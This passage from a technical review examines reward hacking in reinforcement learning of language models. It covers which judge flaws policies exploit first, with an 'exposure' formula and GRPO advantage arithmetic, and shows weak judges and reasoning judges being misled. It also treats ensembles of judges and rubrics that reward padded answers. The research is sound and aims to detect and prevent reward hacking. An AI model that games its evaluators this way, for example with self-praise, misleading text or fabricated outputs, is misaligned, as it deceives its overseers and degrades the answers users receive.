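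*Checking the Checkers* reports that when the trigger was "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and mostly continued with sound arithmetic, reaching 64.3% accuracy. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote imitation code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy was 0.6%. Under an accurate checker, accuracy was 85.6%.

Self-praise in CHERRL was also associated with worse answers, yet it eventually became dominant. This may be because CHERRL adds the bonus on top of the clean score, so self-praise raises the reward for even an excellent answer. In the arithmetic experiments, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so adding the trigger gained nothing.

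### How fast exploitation spreads, and what it costs

On HealthBench, the share of answers with the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share with the fixed layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. To find out why, Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy to produce each feature. It produced the favoured words every time, a warm closing in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the layout in only 66%. They conclude that a pattern spreads slowly if the policy has trouble producing it.

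Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made no real difference to the layout's spread, which suggests that the policy's ability to produce the layout was the limit, not the incentive. On HealthBench, the same increase brought the favoured words to 20% of answers at step 80 instead of step 139. But only one feature was hard to produce, and only one run showed a slow spread, so the conclusion rests on a single case.

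Exploitation also lowered scores on separate benchmarks. The team tested the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, another instruction-following test, and the HealthBench policies on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Fixed layout | 27.3 | no exploitation |
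| Warm closing | no exploitation | 43.2 |

Models began exploiting self-praise last on both datasets, but it did the most damage, so an early onset is a poor guide to how serious a bias will become. The favoured words and warm closings left the HealthBench policies slightly better than the starting model but removed most of the improvement training would otherwise have produced.

The harm would have been easy to miss on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general prompts, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The team suspects that the benchmark's judge shares some of the planted biases.

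### From frequency to exposure

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows the effect of starting frequency more directly. The company asked a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word per run. A word that initially appeared in 7.8% of stories appeared in half of them after 11 training steps. Words that started at 1.6% and 0.3% took 18 and 45 steps, respectively, to reach half. The rarest word, "Tuesday", started at 0.16% and had reached 48% when the run ended at step 100.

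That reward never failed to credit the word. A real judge falls for a given trick only some of the time, and how often differs from trick to trick. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) combine the two rates into one number for each pattern, its exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the share of answers that follow the pattern before training, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step for answers that follow the pattern, measured at the start of training.

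Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. One pattern appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time, so it is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. Another appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner because it is rewarded more often, even though testing the judge alone would rank the second as more dangerous.

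Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with the known one. A hidden rule-based checker recorded whether the answer was correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could exploit 14 kinds of worthless answer, including bare punctuation, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and text imitating a system message.

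The policy almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the team trained it to write some before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with worthless ones, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. This kept a pattern's frequency independent of how easily it fooled a judge.

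They then ran GRPO for 300 steps per run, with seven judges and 36 main runs. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that had the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the main runs. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. In another four, they repeated a main run but used a rule to block one pattern.

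| Predictor, measured before training | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two patterns | 4 runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 correct | 6 | 3 |
| Judge's false-acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The two-pattern runs resemble the worked example. In one run, the first pattern appeared in 2.1% of answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The second appeared in 0.6%, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, respectively, and the policy exploited the first pattern before the second.

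The judge's false-acceptance rate predicts whether a pattern gets exploited at all almost as well as exposure does. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern has higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. Multiplying the false-acceptance rate by frequency helps most when several flaws would fool the judge and the developer wants to know which one the policy will exploit first.

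A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can't replace either measure. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%) but accepted bare punctuation on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. Lyu and colleagues found that onset came after about $281/\text{exposure}^{1.03}$ steps, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For the two patterns in the worked example, the formula gives about 89 and 119 steps. The 90% range is wide, running from about half the predicted step to almost twice it. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation always began earlier than the central prediction but within this range.

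In the two runs where the team blocked the pattern the policy would otherwise have exploited, the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original. A veto on self-praise could fail in the same way if the judge has another flaw with similar exposure.

In six runs, the policy later replaced the first pattern with one that the judge accepted more often. Advantages are relative to the group, so a pattern with a 60% acceptance rate earns little advantage on average once it fills most of a group. If the policy still occasionally writes a pattern with a 90% acceptance rate, that pattern beats the group's average and can take over. Exposure identifies the first exploit, but the judge's false-acceptance rates are a better guide to which may follow.

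### Why hard prompts make exploitation easier

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

GRPO's formula accounts for much of this. Suppose that the judge gives each of 8 answers a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts a share $q$ of them. The mean reward is $q$, so an accepted answer lies $1-q$ above it. The sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

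$$\hat A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Earlier examples in this text divided by the full group size, which removes the factor 7/8. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the version without that factor. The two versions differ by a constant 6%.

| Answers accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
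| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

If the policy can't solve a problem, a worthless answer may be the only one in its group of eight that the judge accepts, and it then gets the largest possible advantage. If the judge accepts none of the eight, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

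Rejected exploits make the contrast sharper. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the advantage of writing a pattern is proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern that fools the judge 60% of the time gains when the judge accepts 20% of the group, but loses slightly on easy problems, where the judge accepts 64%, because honest answers then do better. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time still gains on easy problems, but less than a third as much as when the judge accepts 20%. This explains why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread on the easy problems. Replacing exposure with a score based on this formula raised the 97.4% figure to 99.3%.

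Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for only a small part of the effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, an accepted exploit would still receive about twice the advantage on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, because the group's mean is lower there. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which tracked five GRPO runs with groups of 8, the division enlarged updates on the hardest prompts by only 17% more than on easy ones.

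Easy prompts don't protect against a judge that adds a bonus on top of the task score. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" in tasks with checkable instructions. The word appeared in half of all answers after 38 steps when the policy almost never passed the task, after about 50 steps when it passed from the start, and after 58 and 77 steps in two versions where it could gradually improve. When all answers get the same task score, only the bonus separates them. An answer with the bonus can outscore the correct answers around it, whereas a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts can only match them.

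Under a rubric reward, an answer can gain a lot from false credit for a criterion that few answers in its group meet, but it gains nothing over answers that genuinely meet the criterion. A bias that raises an overall rating works like the bonus until the rating reaches its maximum. The formula for $\hat A$ applies directly to the all-or-nothing reward that Meta used in *AdvancedIF*. The hard prompts there are those with many demanding criteria, so a statement that misleads the judge would receive the largest advantage on them.

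### Would the predictions hold in ordinary rubric training?

Nobody has yet tested exposure with a rubric. A rubric judge usually gives undeserved credit for part of the score, so the natural extension would replace $f$ with the average undeserved credit. Exposure per answer would then equal the amount by which a pattern inflates the starting model's average score. Self-praise inflated it by only 0.0025 in the previous section's example, but the policy could still exploit self-praise first if every other flaw inflated the average even less.

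Another obstacle is that the patterns were planted, so the experiments show what happens once a policy has an exploitable pattern, but not how it acquires one. Of 174,760 answers from the original policy, 19 fell into any of the 14 categories. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern in the main runs spread with an exposure below 1.92. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Rubric artifacts may need less planting, because models already write long answers, headings and confident claims.

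The timing formula doesn't carry over to other set-ups. In Prime Intellect's runs, "Tuesday" began with an exposure of about 0.2. The formula predicts onset after roughly 1,500 steps at that exposure, but the word was in almost half the stories by step 100. One likely reason is that Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested how training settings affect the speed of exploitation in 325 runs that trained small Qwen3 models to write code. Models that cheated more often before training did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate all affected when models reached that rate, and the timing also varied between runs with identical settings. Sampling more answers per prompt could make models reach it sooner, probably because a larger sample is more likely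 to include a rare exploit. Models also reached it sooner when training started with easy prompts than with many other orders. The team suggests that this is because the hard prompts come last, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

Their simulator learns from ten runs of a smaller model how cheating on one prompt affects the others. For eight new settings with a larger model, its median prediction of that point was off by 11.3% on average, while an estimate from five real runs of each setting was off by 23.5%. Prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed that point by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. The simulator needs a program that labels each answer as correct, cheating or neither, which rubric tasks rarely have.

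Exposure is easier to measure. Lyu and colleagues estimated each pattern's frequency from 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number that one of their training runs produces. But this kind of audit covers only the patterns someone thought to look for, and a larger policy may find others.

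## How do misjudged criteria become reward, and does a stronger judge prevent it?

The experiments in the previous section planted a flaw in the judge or the policy to see when exploitation would begin. Mahmoud and colleagues instead trained the same policy twice without planting a flaw, once with a cheap judge and once with a much better one, and measured how much of the credit the policy gained in training was undeserved.

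The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the rubrics came from RubricHub. The training sets contained 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that reasons before it answers, was the strong one. Each judge supplied the reward for one medical run and one science run, all with the same training settings. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

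### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. The example below uses invented figures to apply the formula to the single headache prompt from the first section.

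| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members rejecting it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 3 | met | met | 0 |
| Conveys urgency | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Names the imaging | 2 | not met | met | 3 |
| Advises seeing a clinician | 1 | not met | met | 2 |
| Clear layout | 1 | met | met | 0 |

The new credit has a total weight of 6, and the panel unanimously rejects 2 of that 6, so the rate is 33%. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 50%. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative.

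The rate describes only recent changes in the score, so it leaves out any criterion that the judge has wrongly credited since the start. It can also count the same criterion more than once, because the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint and a borderline criterion may lose its credit and regain it. Once real improvement has stopped, many "new" credits may be regained ones. A high rate late in training therefore doesn't prove that false credit is still accumulating. The reward curves are needed to determine that.

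### A weak judge and a strong one

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In science, most of the weak judge's new credit was false from the first checkpoint. The policy still improved, with the panel's score rising from 0.30 to 0.36 for science answers and from 0.25 to 0.38 for medical answers by step 250. The panel's scores then levelled off or slipped while the weak judge's kept rising. Under the strong judge, the judge's and panel's scores rose together.

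As an external check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weak judge's policy peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, based on the paper's figures, although the paper states the loss as 25%. A fall of 1.5 points on 1,000 prompts would be weak evidence by itself. The downward drift over several checkpoints and the final 3.9-point gap between the policies are more convincing, although each configuration ran only once. The two judges produced similar policies until step 200, so a short trial run would have made the weak judge look adequate.

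A more capable policy did not prevent the problem. With the weak judge and medical prompts, the share of new credit that was false also started near 39% for versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It rose by about 25 points, just as much as for the small policy, even though the panel scored the larger policies' answers higher overall.

The strong judge's remaining 15–28% is harder to interpret, because some of this apparent false credit may be the panel's mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions per domain. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, with F1 scores of 80.2 and 80.1 against their 79.4–81.3. Requiring the panel to be unanimous didn't help much, at 80.5 and 80.3. These results therefore give little reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with the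 strong judge. GPT-4o-mini scored clearly lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, and the fall on HealthBench supports the finding against it. However, the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

### How judges misread criteria

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of false credit. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence naming the requirement the training judge had failed to enforce. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three kinds of misreading. The examples in the table are invented.

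| Misreading | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Advises going to hospital at once and not driving there" | only the advice to go to hospital |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | "States that the headache may be caused by bleeding in the brain" | only the advice to call an ambulance |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | "Recommends a CT scan without contrast" | a general paragraph on brain imaging |

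In nearly all the compound cases, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Incomplete lists made up only about 3% of the total. It may also be unclear whether these were misjudged, because under the grading prompt an answer need not include every item introduced by "such as" or "including". In about half of the unstated cases, the answer never made the claim and the judge inferred it from context. In the other half, the answer made the claim but left out a required reason or qualification.

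*Judging the Judges*, a Berkeley study of judges in rubric training that is unrelated to the length bias work with the same main title, reports real cases of misjudged criteria. One rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini still rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. In another case, the policy named the right hormone but not the process the rubric also required. GPT-4o-mini gave that answer 4.00 and DeepSeek gave it 2.63. The two judges strongly disagreed on about a quarter of 25,600 answers from four runs, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of those disagreements.

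GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, yet the mix of misreadings was almost the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The team concludes that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics and not from the weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, but both judges come from OpenAI, and the labelling method could also make the mixes look alike. GPT-5.4 was asked which requirement the judge had failed to enforce, so if confident wording had swayed the judge, the error would probably be labelled as inferring unstated content. The categories also overlap, since credit for an answer that gives a recommendation without the required reason could count as either of the first two kinds of misreading.

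### Which mistakes carry over to new prompts?

The policy in these runs gained false credit on test prompts it had not trained on, so it must have learned general habits and not just particular answers that the judge accepted. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separate these two kinds of learning in 814 training runs on short factual questions. Their policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters and could answer or write "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and an abstention 0.5.

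One experiment created errors without a pattern by using a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, because the policy had memorised which ones earned reward. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, about the rate expected by chance. By contrast, when a grader's errors followed a pattern, in this case rewarding long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

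Wrong rejections also spread to new questions if they concern a recognisable kind of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When asked new questions, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions. In one comparison, this changed the share of refusals from 5% to 90%.

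Earlier sections treated a wrong rejection as the less harmful error, because the policy can still learn from the next best answer. Here the next best answer was "I don't know", and the policy gave it for a whole category of questions. A rubric judge that regularly rejects a correct but unusual treatment could probably teach a policy to stop recommending it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the policies refused none of the capitals. The stronger judge helped mainly because it did not make a patterned error. It passed on little knowledge, correcting only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions.

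### Do judges that reason hold up better?

GPT-OSS-120B differs from GPT-4o-mini in size and training, as well as in reasoning before it gives a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on these scores. Some learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

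Each judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO training. The policies were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score of the trained policies |
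|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct score, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the reference judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the reference judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

Policies exploited the direct-scoring judges at every size. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Rubrics written by the reference judge made the 14B judge more accurate, but policies still exploited it. That judge gave one overall score, so the test doesn't cover the usual method of checking each criterion separately.

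Agreement on fixed answers was almost no help in predicting which judge would remain reliable during training. The third and fourth rows have the same agreement but opposite outcomes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a similar failure in mathematics. A small model trained to verify answers did well on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers, and training eventually collapsed. Training did not collapse with an untrained verifier.

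In the experiments at Meta and Yale, judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning before scoring were easier to exploit than judges that wrote 200, and the best results came from judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

However, Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of the highest-scoring policies and found that its rising reference scores came from text that misled the reference judge, not from better answers. Changing the judge's instructions did not stop this. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The 8-billion-parameter policy beat that benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

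A likely explanation is that judges trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning also acquire its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit one of these small judges therefore also exploits the reference judge, and its reference score rises. A direct-scoring judge shares fewer weaknesses with the reference judge, so exploitation shows up as a falling reference score. If so, the reasoning judges made exploitation harder to detect but didn't prevent it.

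The reference judge deceived in the Meta and Yale runs was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. Their three-model panel found no comparable collapse. Their training judge had to give a verdict on each criterion, which may be harder to manipulate than a single overall score. Their runs may also have been too short to show a collapse. They ended at around step 475, while the reference scores in the Meta and Yale runs rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, although steps in the two set-ups do not represent equal amounts of training.

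### Can a panel of judges catch what one judge misses?

If judges make different mistakes, an answer that fools one should fail with the others. Researchers first tested this with learned reward models. Coste and colleagues used preference labels generated by a model and concluded that ensembles of reward models effectively reduce over-optimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion.

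In one study, researchers pretrained five copies of a small language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models of each size. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. Ensembles of five outperformed single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked against every ensemble because all its members made the same error. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

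Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit in a formula. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four judges' scores halves the typical error if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average of four judges still has 74% of a single judge's typical error, and adding more judges can't bring it below 63%. Dividing a single judge's error variance, $\sigma^2$, by the error variance of the panel's average gives the number of independent judges to which the panel is equivalent.

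Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven families was worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People disagree on many of these items, so the error rate would probably be lower for clear rubric criteria. With the same correlation, a panel of three, such as the one that defines the exploitation rate, would be worth about 1.7 independent votes.

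Training makes shared errors more important than these figures suggest, because the policy moves towards whatever is still rewarded. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble of unbiased reward models leads to the policy that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the result is the policy that their biased average would produce.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four models as the reward for solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy still rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which makes this a weaker test than four independent judges would have been. Yue and Vance also tried a majority vote of five judges on the former capitals. The vote rejected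 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers, and the two policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

How a panel combines its scores also affects which exploits it can stop. If a phrase leads one of five judges to add 0.2, averaging reduces the bonus to 0.04, but GRPO still enlarges that to a full-sized advantage when the answers otherwise tie. Taking the lowest score would remove the bonus but let a single harsh judge block a good answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall than the mean or the median. Afrin and Shihab tested six rules for combining the scores of five judges, choosing among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. None clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers.

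*Judging the Judges* introduces RaRE, a rubric-training method that uses disagreement between judges as a signal. RaRE gives more weight to a judge that is confident in its rating. If two judges differ by more than a set amount, it replaces the answer's reward with the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from that answer. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics and tested it on the English part of HealthBench.

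| Source of the reward | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek | 30.7% |
| Same pair, disputed answers dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| Same pair and weighting, disputed answers dropped | 36.4% |

Neither combination beat its better member until the team dropped the disputed answers. GPT-4o-mini both graded this test and supplied some of the rewards, but RaRE also came first when another company's model regraded the answers.

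The size of the gain is less certain, because the results change erratically with the threshold. On a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 31.4% to 33.0%, while dropping 2% lowered it to 27.3%. Such a small change in the data seems unlikely to lower the score by four points unless results vary that much from one training run to the next. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

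Dropping an answer also protects less than penalising it would. If a vague phrase misleads only one of the two judges, the policy gains no reward from it, but training doesn't discourage the phrase either. If it misleads both, they agree and the policy receives the full reward. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Raising an answer's true quality and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

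### What better judging costs

Price is a poor guide to how well a judge will train a policy. In the Berkeley experiments, RaRE's two judges cost \$4.46 for a run of 6,400 answers. GPT-4o cost \$18.42 and produced a policy that scored 33.5%, slightly below the one trained with the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies each generated about a million answers. At the Berkeley rates, judging a million answers would cost roughly \$700 with RaRE and \$2,900 with GPT-4o, and more if the judge had to explain its verdict on every criterion.

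In the Berkeley runs, GPT-OSS-120B also trained a slightly worse policy than GPT-4o-mini, at 32.2%. This seems to contradict the earlier comparison of the two judges, but the Berkeley runs were less than a hundredth as long. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, which used much larger steps, the weak judge's disadvantage on HealthBench had barely appeared after 100 steps. The Berkeley result is therefore weak evidence about which judge would work better in a long run.

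Reasoning judges take a lot of compute even when they are small. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, and a full run took about 120 hours. Having the judge compare answers in pairs made training about six times slower, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers in a group. Training with the pairwise reasoning judge still produced a policy that scored well by misleading its evaluators.

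Changing the training algorithm may take fewer resources than changing the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that discourages large gradients, which tended to appear when exploitation began. In its mathematics experiments, a small judge soon rewarded stray brackets and HTML tags when the method wasn't used. A weaker judge with the method gave the same result as a stronger judge without it. The method assumes that exploits are unstable and depend on exact details of the text. A habit like giving a recommendation without the required reason may be stable, and the researchers warn that their method could even encourage exploitation where a false reward is stable.

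## Can a rubric be exploited when every criterion is judged correctly?

Even a judge that never misread a criterion would reward only what the rubric mentions, which is how the answer with the dangerous painkiller dose in the first section could get full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in their medical run with the strong judge, where judging errors contributed less.

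### The same judges with and without a rubric

The team had the starting model and the fully trained policy answer 500 medical prompts. The three frontier models on the reference panel then compared the answers twice, first using each prompt's rubric and then seeing only the question and the two answers. In the comparison without the rubric, they rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

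The panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues report them.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
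| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges individually also preferred the starting model. The panel's majority picked a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. On 304 of these (70%), it preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric but the starting model when judging without it.

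Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. On medical prompts, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. On science prompts, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Why adding content raises the score

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. They cover facts, lists of symptoms, advice to see a doctor and features of style. Absence-based criteria, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", penalise errors or unwanted content and carried 8.6%.

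During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of presence-based criteria to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria requiring a specific factual statement rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

A presence-based criterion can still require a true statement. For example, an answer can meet "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass" only by making that correct statement. But the criterion doesn't cover the answer's other claims. Suppose a rubric for the headache question has nine presence-based criteria and one absence-based criterion, "contains no false statements", all with equal weight, and the judge makes no mistakes.

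| Answer | Claims | False claims | Presence-based criteria met | No false statements | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 0 | 4 | met | 0.5 | −1.07 |
| Medium | 10 | 1 | 6 | not met | 0.6 | −0.27 |
| Long | 20 | 2 | 8 | not met | 0.8 | +1.34 |

The only answer without errors gets the lowest advantage. Training would reinforce the long answer even if it told the user that relief from a painkiller rules out a bleed, which could be fatal advice. Further false claims don't lower the score, because the answer loses the accuracy point with the first one. The short answer would beat the long one only if the accuracy criterion had more than 31% of the total weight.

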